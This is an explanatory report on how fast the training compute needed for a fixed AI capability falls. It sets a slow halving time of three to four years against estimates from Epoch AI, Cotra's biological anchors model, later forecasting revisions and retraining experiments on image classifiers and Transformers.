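# Slower algorithmic progress in AI: what a compute-halving time of three to four years would mean and how it would show in the data

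## Halving times, training compute and the rates to be compared

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of capability. Researchers usually state its speed as a halving time, the time it takes for that amount of computation to drop by half. When the halving time is short, many laboratories can soon afford to match a model that only the richest can afford to train this year, and the richest can train more capable models on the same machines. Most further gains have to come from more machines if the halving time is long.

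In the slow case, the halving time is three to four years, so a model that takes 100 units of computation to train today would take 79 to 84 units a year from now. Forecasters have taken similar rates seriously. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report used the computation that transformative AI might require to estimate when it would arrive. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) puts the report's assumed gain at about 30 percent a year, which is only slightly faster than the slow case.

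Estimates from actual models are much higher. Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), guesses that the computation needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50 times. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3 to 60 times for existing estimates. The standard reference, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), estimates that the computation needed halves about every eight months. Even the top of the wide 90 percent interval in the published version, around 2 to 22 months, is well below three years.

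So the slow case is an outlier, but the estimates that contradict it are imprecise. Ho points out that the error bars of the individual estimates together run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year, a range that just includes the slow case at its lower end. The newest data do not favor the slow case. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, though larger training runs also lower the loss.

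### Training compute and the capability curve

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10^23 FLOP. Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) processed in training. A faster or cheaper chip performs the same operations sooner or for less money, so better hardware does not change the halving time.

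We can plot capability against training compute on a logarithmic scale, where each step to the right multiplies compute by ten. On a broad index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, researchers usually treat the relation as a rising straight line. A percentage score on a single benchmark fits a straight line badly, since it flattens out near 100. Better methods move the line to the left, so that reaching the same capability takes less compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes an example from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in which an improvement that halves the compute needed lets a developer reach 40 percent on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60 percent for $50 million instead of $100 million.

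The shift has a vertical reading too: more capability for the same compute. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, consider both readings, and their main model writes capability as

C = k log F + b

where F is training compute, k is the slope of the line and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. If new methods make each operation worth E old ones, the line moves left by log E and rises by k log E. Anyone who observes the rise therefore has to divide by k to get the efficiency gain. Suppose that tenfold more compute buys 10 points on the index, and that this year's models score 5 points higher than last year's at equal compute. The gain is 10^(5/10), or about 3.2 times. If tenfold more compute really buys only 5 points, the same rise amounts to a tenfold gain. A modest error in the slope is enough to turn one published rate into another.

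All of this assumes that the old and new lines are parallel. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the measured gain depends on the scale of the training run and on which older algorithm serves as the reference. Byrnes shows how this can affect a halving time with an example in which developers adopt a method in 2018 that helps ten times as much at the scale of 2025 as at the scale of 2018, and afterwards change only the size of their training runs. The usual statistical methods would record a further tenfold algorithmic gain over those seven years, although nobody had improved the algorithms in that time.

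### Effective compute and the conversion formula

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) defined it by how much more efficiently developers could train the leading models of 2018 than scale up 2012 models to the same capability with more compute, parameters and data but no new ideas. From 2012 to 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and efficiency in image recognition improved 25-fold. Multiplying these gives a 7.5 million-fold rise in effective compute. Hernandez and Brown called this figure speculative because image recognition may not represent the whole field.

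A halving of the compute needed is a doubling of effective compute for a developer whose actual compute stays the same. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, put it this way: if each year's innovations cut the compute for a fixed performance in half, effective compute doubles every 12 months. More generally, if the compute needed halves every T months, it falls by a factor of 2^(t/T) after t months, and setting t to 12 gives

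yearly factor = 2^(12/T).

Hernandez and Brown's halving time for image recognition was 16 months, which corresponds to a yearly factor of 2^(12/16), or 1.68. Dividing 3.61 by the base-ten logarithm of the yearly factor gives the halving time in months. That logarithm is also the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) gained per year. This is the most convenient unit for comparing rates, because orders of magnitude add up over the years while factors multiply.

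| Case | Halving time | Efficiency gain per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Gain over five years | Time to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 36 to 48 months | 1.19 to 1.26 times | 0.075 to 0.10 | 2.4 to 3.2 times | 10 to 13 years |
| Eight-month | 8 months | 2.8 times | 0.45 | about 180 times | 2.2 years |
| Tenfold | 3.6 months | 10 times | 1.0 | 100,000 times | 1 year |

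If a model takes 10^25 FLOP to train today, matching it in five years would still take thirty to forty times GPT-3's training compute in the slow case. It would take about half of GPT-3's compute in the eight-month case and a thousandth in the tenfold case.

Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, but he finds that rate hard to believe over long periods. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, which at that rate implies a million-fold difference in efficiency between two designs that do not look that different. He attributes some of the gain to improvements that grow with scale, and much of the rest to better data.

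### Better data counts as algorithmic progress

The word "algorithmic" is too narrow for what researchers measure. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page includes gains from data quality and training techniques as well as algorithms, and any comparison of released models combines all three. Ho thinks that data account for most of the gains. Developers have moved from raw web text to heavily filtered and often machine-written text aimed at the tasks they care about.

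The halving time depends heavily on which improvements are counted, as an example from Byrnes shows. Nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about 600 times less to train, seven years later. Byrnes's rough guess is that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, tuning to the hardware 2.5 and better data 8. Cheaper hardware and tuning reduce the cost but not the FLOP count, so they don't affect the compute-halving time. Better algorithms and data together reduce training compute 40-fold in seven years, a halving time of about 16 months, while algorithms alone reduce it 5-fold, a halving time of three years.

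On these guesses, the slow case would be right about learning algorithms in the narrow sense but wrong by more than a factor of two about the compute needed for a fixed capability. Byrnes reaches a similar figure for the field as a whole. He puts the gain from core learning algorithms since 2018 at under ten times, or about 30 percent a year, excluding the Transformer (the network design behind current language models) and one correction to how developers balance model size against data. His figure and Ho's partly measure different things. The halving times in the table include gains from data.

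### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some earlier model already had. Release dates, benchmark scores and estimates of training compute are enough to measure it. In *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, Aaron Scher (2025) estimated that this compute fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on how he averaged. Frontier progress concerns capabilities that no model has yet reached, and how much more a given amount of compute can achieve with better methods. Measuring it requires testing what the old methods would achieve with today's compute, and hardly anyone runs that experiment.

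Catch-up should be faster because followers know that a capability can be achieved, and sometimes how. They can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities and used 3 percent of its training compute. But Ho observes that if the largest run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation helps later developers match that model with less compute but does not help a new run of 10^25 FLOP surpass it.

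Hernandez and Brown give a reason to expect the opposite. The step that first makes a capability possible may save far more compute than all the later refinements. They reckon that scaling up a 2013 game-playing method to the level of AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, could easily have needed 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo took. Catch-up charts leave out that saving because they start from AlphaGo itself.

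Cotra's 2020 forecast was about a transformative model that nobody had trained, and she lengthened her halving times partly because researchers could not yet optimize for such a model directly. Fast catch-up is therefore weaker evidence about her forecast, though it is strong evidence against slow progress on capabilities that already exist.

### Running costs and the two horizons

The price of running a model is separate from the compute needed to train it. Prices fall when chips get cheaper or competition cuts margins, even if training methods stay the same. Price and training compute can also move in opposite directions. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher, but it costs more to run because it writes many more tokens per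 answer at a similar price per token.

Some published rates combine estimates from training with estimates from running costs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a central figure equal to about 2.5 times a year, or a halving time of nine months. Tadepalli wants to know how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips can run, so the primary estimate behind the figure comes from running costs and is pooled with three estimates from training. The figure is therefore close to the eight-month case but does not directly confirm it.

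The word "horizon" also has two meanings here. In the biological anchors report, the training horizon is how much experience a model must process before it is clear whether a change to it helped. Cotra set separate halving times for short and long training horizons. The evaluation nonprofit METR uses "time horizon" for the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. A model that learns mostly by predicting the next word has a very short training horizon, because it gets feedback almost at once, but it may still complete tasks that take a person a day. Alexander therefore confuses the two meanings when he argues that METR's results rule out the version of Cotra's forecast with a horizon of seconds. METR's chart measures capability and doesn't show which of Cotra's halving times applies.

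### Capability growth in the slow case

Even when algorithmic progress is slow, capability can rise because developers train with more compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. With the slow case's algorithmic gain of 1.19 to 1.26 times a year, effective compute grows about sixfold a year. It grows 14-fold in the eight-month case and 50-fold in the tenfold case.

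In orders of magnitude a year, these come to a little under 0.8, 1.15 and 1.7. If capability rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, the best models in the slow case would improve at about two-thirds of the pace of the eight-month case and a little under half the pace of the tenfold case. This gap is far smaller than the one between efficiency gains of 3 times and 100,000 times over five years, and on a chart of the most capable models the slow case would appear only as a gentler slope. The difference becomes much larger if training runs stop growing, because efficiency then has to supply the whole gain. In the slow case, a tenfold rise in effective compute would then take ten years or more, compared with about 15 months when runs are growing.

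## Forecasts by judgement for short and long training horizons

For her 2020 forecast of transformative AI, Ajeya Cotra chose halving times of 2 to 3.5 years. She knew of only two papers that had tried to measure the rate of algorithmic progress systematically, and neither was mainly about language models. The upper part of her range overlaps with the slow case of three to four years. She assumed the slowest progress for the hypotheses under which transformative AI would need the least compute.

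Her report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), forecasts when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, which Epoch AI describes as one whose copies would together affect the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. For each year, the forecast compares the compute needed for the training run with the compute a developer could afford. The compute needed is first estimated for 2020 methods and falls as algorithms improve, while the affordable compute grows as chips get cheaper and budgets rise. Training becomes possible when the affordable compute reaches the amount needed. As *Transformative AI and Compute* points out, the effects of budget, chip prices and algorithmic progress multiply, so doubling algorithmic efficiency brings that date forward by as much as doubling the budget.

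Nobody knew how much compute the methods of 2020 would need, so Cotra based six guesses on biology. Her evolution anchor is all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons, and her lifetime anchor is what one human brain performs by the age of 32. Her genome anchor assumes a model that computes about as much per second as the brain and has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The other three assume the same computing speed but as many parameters as neural networks of that speed usually have, and they differ from one another only in the training horizon.

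### Short, medium and long horizons

Cotra measures the training horizon in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which for text is three or four words. Her short horizons run from 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds (about 17 minutes), medium horizons from there to a million (about 12 days), and long horizons from there to a billion (about 32 years).

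A model that answers true-or-false questions about a sentence may have a horizon no longer than the sentence. For a customer service model, Cotra took the length of a phone call as a cautious estimate. She expected the real horizon to be much shorter, partly because learning to write sensible English is likely to be a significant part of the training. She thought transformative abilities might still need horizons of years. Some may be abilities that humans evolved through natural selection, which gives feedback only once a generation.

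The horizon enters the estimate of training compute directly:

training FLOP = R × H × K·P^α

Here R is the FLOP the model performs per subjective second, H is the horizon in subjective seconds and P is the number of parameters. K·P^α is the number of data points needed, with K and α estimated from theory and earlier training runs. Cotra's central values were about 10^16 for R and 3 × 10^14 for P, which give roughly 10^13 data points. With a horizon of one second, the total is 10^29 FLOP, a million times GPT-3's training compute. Cotra multiplied whole probability distributions rather than central values, and her totals were about ten times higher. Training with a horizon 1,000 times longer takes 1,000 times as much compute, because the model has to run 1,000 times longer for each data point.

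She called the horizon her "biggest source of uncertainty", and later work did not reduce it much. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, based on research at Epoch AI, reaches the weak conclusion that forecasters cannot in practice use the horizon to estimate the compute for transformative AI. The horizon is hard to measure accurately, and the formula leaves out the compute saved by curriculum learning, in which a model starts on easier tasks and moves to harder ones. If such a method shortened the average horizon tenfold, it would cut training compute tenfold all at once. That would count as algorithmic progress, but it would appear as a single drop rather than a steady halving every two or three years.

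### Halving times and ceilings

Cotra gave each hypothesis its own halving time and its own ceiling, the most compute that better methods could save relative to 2020. The table also shows how long it would take to reach each ceiling at the stated rate, and the probability she assigned to each hypothesis. She left the remaining 10 percent for the possibility that all six hypotheses were too low.

| Hypothesis | Median FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Halving time | Ceiling | Time to reach the ceiling | Probability |
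|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 100-fold | 23 years | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 3 years | 100-fold | 20 years | 20% |
| Genome anchor | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 1,000-fold | 30 years | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 1,000-fold | 20 years | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2 years | 10,000-fold | 27 years | 15% |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 | 2 years | 100,000-fold | 33 years | 10% |

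Cotra therefore expected a halving time of three to four years only for the lifetime anchor, the short horizon and the genome anchor, which together have 35 percent of the probability. She expected two years for the medium and long horizons. Her rates, averaged in orders of magnitude and weighted by the probabilities of the six hypotheses, come to a factor of about 1.35 a year, close to the 30 percent that Alexander attributes to her.

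She expected progress to be fastest under the hypotheses with the highest compute requirements. She reasoned that a very low requirement implies that the methods of 2020 are quite good, so researchers have little left to improve. If training takes as much computation as the whole of evolution, the methods are extremely wasteful and there should be many ways to improve them. This is a good argument that more total improvement is possible, but a weaker one that it will come faster. A field with a lot of room for improvement can still move slowly if nobody knows how to make the improvements.

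The times in the table are the number of halvings multiplied by the halving time. A hundredfold saving takes 6.6 halvings, or 20 years at three years each. Cotra's projections run from 2025 to 2100, so the short-horizon projection would reach its ceiling around 2045 and the evolution projection in the late 2050s. The slowdown starts earlier because she used logistic curves, which rise at a steady rate and then flatten as they approach the limit. The ceilings are also approximate. For the short horizon, she has the median requirement falling from 10^31 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP by 2100, a saving of about thirtyfold rather than a hundredfold.

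The ceilings on efficiency gains look too low today. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a hundredfold gain takes a little over four years, so developers would have reached the short-horizon ceiling by about 2025. That ceiling can still be right only if much of the gain on existing language models does not carry over to a transformative one.

### From 16 months to two or three years

Cotra relied mainly on the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown measured for image recognition on the ImageNet benchmark. They also cited a similar trend in commercial software for linear programming, a standard method of optimization. On fixed hardware, the time to solve a set of such problems had halved about every 13 months for 21 years.

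Her other source was Grace's *Algorithmic progress in six domains* (2013), which found that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware and had mostly come in small steps. Cotra did not study this work in detail. Most of it concerned tasks outside machine learning, and its results were hard to convert into halving times. She relied on Paul Christiano, one of her technical advisors, who thought it consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. A rough conversion gives a similar range of 18 to 36 months, assuming that hardware doubles in speed every 18 months and algorithms deliver 50 to 100 percent as many doublings.

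She then lengthened these figures by judgement, without a formula. Her halving times of two, three and 3.5 years are 1.5, 2.25 and 2.6 times as long as 16 months. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, reconstructs the adjustment from 14 months instead and gets a factor of about 1.7.

Cotra wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. She expected many readers to change her assumptions, some of them toward faster progress. When she announced the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described its numerical estimates in general as "very much in flux". Her halving times cover only steady, incremental improvement. She separately considered the chance of a breakthrough that makes an impossible training run feasible.

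### Do narrow benchmarks improve faster?

Cotra's main argument for longer halving times is that researchers could optimize directly for ImageNet, which has a clear score, but not yet for a transformative model. Any reduction in the compute needed to train such a model would have to come indirectly, for example when a better design for image classifiers also helped a general model. Cotra added that a general model might need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control, before its total training compute halved.

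Some arithmetic supports the last point. Suppose a model is trained in three skills that each need 100 units of compute, and that the compute needed halves every 16 months for two of them and every 48 months for the third. After four years the total has fallen from 300 to 75, an average halving time of 24 months. Over the next four years it falls only to 28, a halving time of 34 months, because the slow skill now accounts for most of the compute. But this calculation holds only if each skill needs separate compute. A language model learns to translate, summarize and write code in the same network and largely in the same training run, so a better training method can reduce the compute needed for all of them at once.

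The argument about direct optimization is less convincing. Hernandez and Brown measured the compute needed to match the accuracy of a 2012 model, but most ImageNet researchers were not competing to reduce it. Some of the forecasters whose reasoning Hadshar collected expected slow progress on ImageNet because, they argued, leading researchers aim for accuracy rather than efficiency. This also suggests that the 16-month trend was itself partly a by-product of work on accuracy, in which case Cotra was correcting for a smaller difference than she thought.

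Alexander makes a different objection in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He writes that later research found the apparent speed of progress to vary by an order of magnitude between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and hard ones. Matching a 2012 classifier was easy by 2019, while pushing the frontier of AI is hard, so on his account Cotra should have shortened the ImageNet halving time. She applied much the same idea when she compared her six hypotheses, giving faster progress to those with more room for improvement. Yet even her fastest rate is slower than the ImageNet rate, although ImageNet is a far easier problem than any of the six.

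Directness and room for improvement affect the forecast in opposite directions, and in 2020 she had little basis for deciding which would matter more. Since then, general language models have become the product that the richest laboratories compete on, which removes much of the reason to expect general capabilities to improve more slowly than a narrow benchmark.

### The 2022 tournament and Hobbhahn's revision

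Two years after Cotra's report, other forecasters produced comparable figures. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. In one question, participants forecast how much training efficiency on ImageNet would improve over the 2012 classifier by the end of 2024 and by the end of 2030. From the superforecasters' median answers, Hadshar infers a halving time of 1.6 years. The pessimistic ends of their forecasts imply 3.4 years, which is within the slow case. About thirty superforecasters answered each of the questions relevant to Cotra's model.

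These forecasters expected ImageNet progress to slow a little. Those who extended the existing trend gave forecasts above the median, while those at or below it assumed that the trend would weaken. The reasons for slower progress included a possible hard minimum on the computation an image classifier needs, and the chance that researchers would stop working on the problem. But some forecasters noted that several recent models already used much less computation than the reference model, and that efficiency becomes more valuable as compute becomes scarce.

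The tournament's median of 1.6 years does not directly correct Cotra's 2 to 3.5, because the tournament question covered one narrow task over six years, while her rates covered six hypotheses about transformative AI until 2100. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* calls extrapolating from the tournament question to her forecasts "a bit of a stretch", while noting that Cotra also relied heavily on past trends. Hadshar applies the same rough factor of 1.7 to the tournament figures, which raises the median to 2.72 years, with a range from 2.55 to 5.78. After that adjustment, the superforecasters and Cotra hardly disagree, which is unsurprising since both started from the same ImageNet trend.

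The adjustment also made little difference to the date of transformative AI in Cotra's model, partly because Hadshar's calculation kept Cotra's ceilings on algorithmic progress. The medium-horizon hypothesis reaches its 1,000-fold limit around 2041 with a halving time of 1.6 years and around 2052 with one of 2.72 years, after which the halving time no longer matters. The superforecasters' inputs as a whole gave a median date of about 2090, forty years later than Cotra's. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, but they expected chip prices to fall more slowly and, above all, spending on training runs to grow much more slowly.

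Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research also reworked the model in 2022. He used a halving time of 1.3 to 1.6 years, which means efficiency multiplies by 1.5 to 1.7 each year. The median date in his version was 2036, compared with 2052 in Cotra's calculation. He also changed several other inputs, including the computing power a model needs relative to the brain and the weight on each hypothesis, so algorithmic progress accounts for only part of the sixteen-year difference. His most aggressive version used halving times of 1 to 1.3 years and had a median of about 2032. By the end of 2023 he thought even that version was too slow, and his own median was 2030 or earlier.

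In a passage that Alexander quotes, Hobbhahn also called the model overconfident because it treated algorithmic efficiency as a single fixed value rather than a distribution that changes over time. If halving times of one year and three years are equally likely, the efficiency gain after six years is 64-fold in the fast case and 4-fold in the slow one. A model that uses the average of two years gives 8-fold and leaves out the early date that the fast case implies.

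### The 2026 retrospective

Alexander's retrospective takes its numbers from a 2025 report card by John Crox, who checked Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model against data and projections from Epoch AI. Davidson's version added the possibility that AI speeds up its own development and moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and chip prices. They had assumed algorithmic progress of about 1.3 times a year, while Epoch AI's figure was 3.0 times, a halving time of about seven and a half months. Epoch AI's figure for growth in training compute was also higher than theirs, at 3.6 times a year, partly because developers were running each training run for longer. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold they had expected. With the new numbers, Davidson's model gave a date of 2030.

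Alexander describes the distance to be covered as twelve orders of magnitude. By a rough calculation starting from 2020, growth of 3.6-fold a year would cover it by about 2042, and growth of 10.7-fold a year by about 2032. Correcting only algorithmic progress and keeping the old forecast for compute gives 2033, so nearly all of the shift comes from algorithmic progress. Keeping the faster growth in compute but replacing the threefold rate of algorithmic progress with the slow case gives 2038 or 2039. On these assumptions, slow algorithmic progress would cause a delay of about seven years, provided that training runs kept growing at the same pace.

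Faster progress makes the choice of horizon less important but not negligible, so Alexander is only partly right to argue that it matters little next to growth rates of this size. Cotra's medians for the short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart, more than half of the distance he describes. Covering that gap takes about 13 years at the growth she and Davidson expected and about 7 years at the later figure.

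He concludes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. Her own version would have needed a second change, because it caps algorithmic progress. She expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion and use about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and affordable compute to grow about 1.9-fold a year after that. The medium-horizon requirement is almost eight orders of magnitude higher than the 2025 figure. With her two-year halving time, affordable compute meets the falling requirement around 2044. If efficiency instead improves threefold a year, the gains reach their 1,000-fold ceiling by 2031. Growth in compute then has to cover the rest, so affordable compute meets the requirement in 2043, only about a year earlier. At the same rate without the ceiling, this happens in 2035 or 2036.

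The rate matters more for the short horizon because its requirement is much lower. For that horizon, the crossing moves from 2037 to 2034 with the faster rate, and to 2031 without the ceiling. These dates are cruder than her own because the calculations ignore her limit on spending and the gradual flattening of her curves. But they show that a low ceiling can delay the forecast date as much as a long halving time can, and nobody could tell from a chart of the first few years whether the trend was about to flatten or would continue.

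## Experiments that retrain old and new methods

The 16-month halving time that Cotra started from came from an experiment in which researchers trained image classifiers from different years under the same conditions and recorded how much compute each one needed to reach the same score. With this design, researchers don't have to guess how much compute a company used to train a released model, and they can change one component at a time. But training is expensive, so most such experiments use very small models. The result also depends on whether researchers tune the old method as carefully as the new one.

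### Image classifiers from 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses included the correct label for 79.1 percent of test images. They trained the later networks on the same dataset, mostly using public code, and counted compute only until each network matched that score. They calculated compute by multiplying the FLOP per image by the number of images in one pass through the data and the number of passes.

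Six networks held the efficiency record in turn: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, MobileNet, two versions of ShuffleNet and EfficientNet. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which gives the 16-month halving time. GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each pass took about 2.6 times as much computation. ShuffleNet saved more by reducing the computation per pass.

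The result was sensitive to small choices. AlexNet reached 99.6 percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping there would have reduced the measured gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that lowers the learning rate (the size of each training step), which often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of 2 to 4. That increase equals 16 to 32 months of progress at the rate they measured.

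The rate changed little with a higher target. The compute needed to match the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger network than AlexNet, halved every 17 months. Progress was much faster in translation, where the Transformer matched a model from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, a halving time of six months. These results all predate modern language models. The ImageNet figures also leave out gains from better data, because every network trained on the same images.

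### Taking a small Transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on language models in a paper published in November 2025 and revised in November 2026. They began with ablations, removing or swapping one component at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed. They used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which was tiny even by the standards of 2018. They compared the variants at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach, which takes about 10^15 FLOP.

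| Change from the older to the newer component | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent (the rule for updating parameters) | 1.67 times |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU (the function inside each layer) | 1.17 times |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | 1.09 times |
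| A cosine schedule for the learning rate instead of older schedules | under 1.05 times |

These gains do not multiply. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer that used the older normalization, position encoding, activation function and learning-rate schedule together. If the single-component gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. (Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7 times.) They suggest that an old component does more harm in a modern system than it did in its original one. Estimating progress by combining separately published improvements will therefore overstate it.

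### Gains that grow with compute

The largest gain came from replacing the whole architecture. Before the Transformer, most language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time and keep a running memory. In the first version of the paper, the modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The revision raises the figure at 10^15 FLOP to 7.9.

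A method whose efficiency gain grows with training compute is a scale-dependent innovation. To measure the growth, Gundlach and colleagues trained both architectures at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, on the same web text. They searched for the best learning rate for each architecture separately, then fitted a curve to each:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, A is a constant for each architecture, and 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that remains however good the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. The fitted exponent α is 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To reach the same loss as a Transformer, an LSTM needs compute that grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The ratio of LSTM compute to Transformer compute therefore grows as the Transformer's C^0.39, so each tenfold increase in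 the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

The other scale-dependent innovation is the corrected rule for dividing compute between model size and data. The earlier rule, named after Kaplan, put most additional compute into larger models. The later one, named after the model Chinchilla, increases data about as fast as parameters. Gundlach and colleagues used published formulas instead of training runs to calculate the efficiency gain. The two rules give similar results around 10^20 FLOP, and the newer one is 3.7 times as efficient at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

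They then extended the curves to the compute of the largest models. In the first version of the paper, the total gain since the LSTM was more than 20,000 times at around 10^23 FLOP, and the yearly rate was 2.23 times. For 2012 to 2023, the total gain was 6,930 times in the first version and 3,360 times in the revised one. The revised total is the product of 352 for the switch to Transformers, 3.7 for the new balance of model size and data, and 2.6 for everything that does not depend on scale. It corresponds to a gain of 2.1 times a year, or a halving time of about eleven months. The first two factors, which depend on scale, account for 88 percent of the revised total when measured logarithmically.

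This is still a little slower than the eight-month estimate from released models, which implies a 22,000-fold gain over the same years. The remaining factor of 6.5 could come from better data, tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), many small innovations or an error in the exponents.

The choice of reference matters even more than the total. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network for each token, trained with exponentially more compute each year. Their efficiency appears to improve by 63 percent a year compared with an LSTM. It does not improve at all compared with an ordinary Transformer, assuming the mixture-of-experts design always saves half the compute. Both calculations are correct, but only the second measures improvements since the Transformer.

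### The rate at fixed compute

Measured progress is far slower at a fixed small scale. The 7.9-fold gain at 10^15 FLOP from 2012 to 2023 works out to 1.21 times a year, or a halving time of 44 months, which is within the slow case. Gundlach and colleagues then multiply this gain by estimates from other papers for mixture-of-experts designs (2 times), better datasets (3 times) and tokenizers (1.6 times). This raises the total to about 76 times and shortens the halving time to 21 months.

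*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, repeats the calculation at 10^18 FLOP with figures from the first version. The gain at that scale is 155-fold, compared with 21,400-fold when compute grows as it did historically. Forethought spreads both gains over 2017 to 2025 and gets halving times of about 13 and 7 months. These dates are debatable, since Gundlach and colleagues count from 2012. Over those thirteen years, a 155-fold gain would mean a halving time of 21 months. But they took their LSTM recipe mostly from a 2017 study, which gives some support to the later start.

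Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer, a one-time change. Without it, counting only the 2.6-fold gain that does not depend on scale, the halving time over 2012 to 2023 is eight years, longer than the three to four years of the slow case. Tadepalli notes that this rate of progress is far below the rates found with other measures of efficiency.

Steven Byrnes estimates a somewhat faster rate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, at 30 percent a year, which halves compute needs every 32 months. He thinks improvements to core learning algorithms have raised efficiency at most tenfold since 2018, based on rough factors of up to 3 for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 for five smaller changes together, and 2 for tricks that the ablations missed. He puts methods that let models handle long texts in a separate category, which he considers very important but cannot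 quantify. He also counts better data separately, as well as reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, because he thinks these last two change what a model can do more than how efficiently it learns. Byrnes calls himself a non-expert and relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, so his figure is not independent support.

A separate experiment had a similar result. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares training recipes from GPT-2 (2019) to OLMo-2 (2025), an open model, each of which can be trained on public datasets from the same period. The runs used 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. Because losses on different datasets are not comparable, the paper measures performance on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. Over the six years, newer recipes improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7 and newer data improved it by a factor of 12.

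| Measurement | Compute | Gain per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown: image classifiers, 2012 to 2019 | to match AlexNet | 1.68 times | 16 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues: total, 2012 to 2023 | growing to 10^22 FLOP | 2.1 times | 11 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues: tested innovations only | 10^15 FLOP | 1.21 times | 44 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues: with estimates for data and other methods | 10^15 FLOP | 1.48 times | 21 months |
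| Forethought: total, 2017 to 2025 | 10^18 FLOP | 1.9 times | 13 months |
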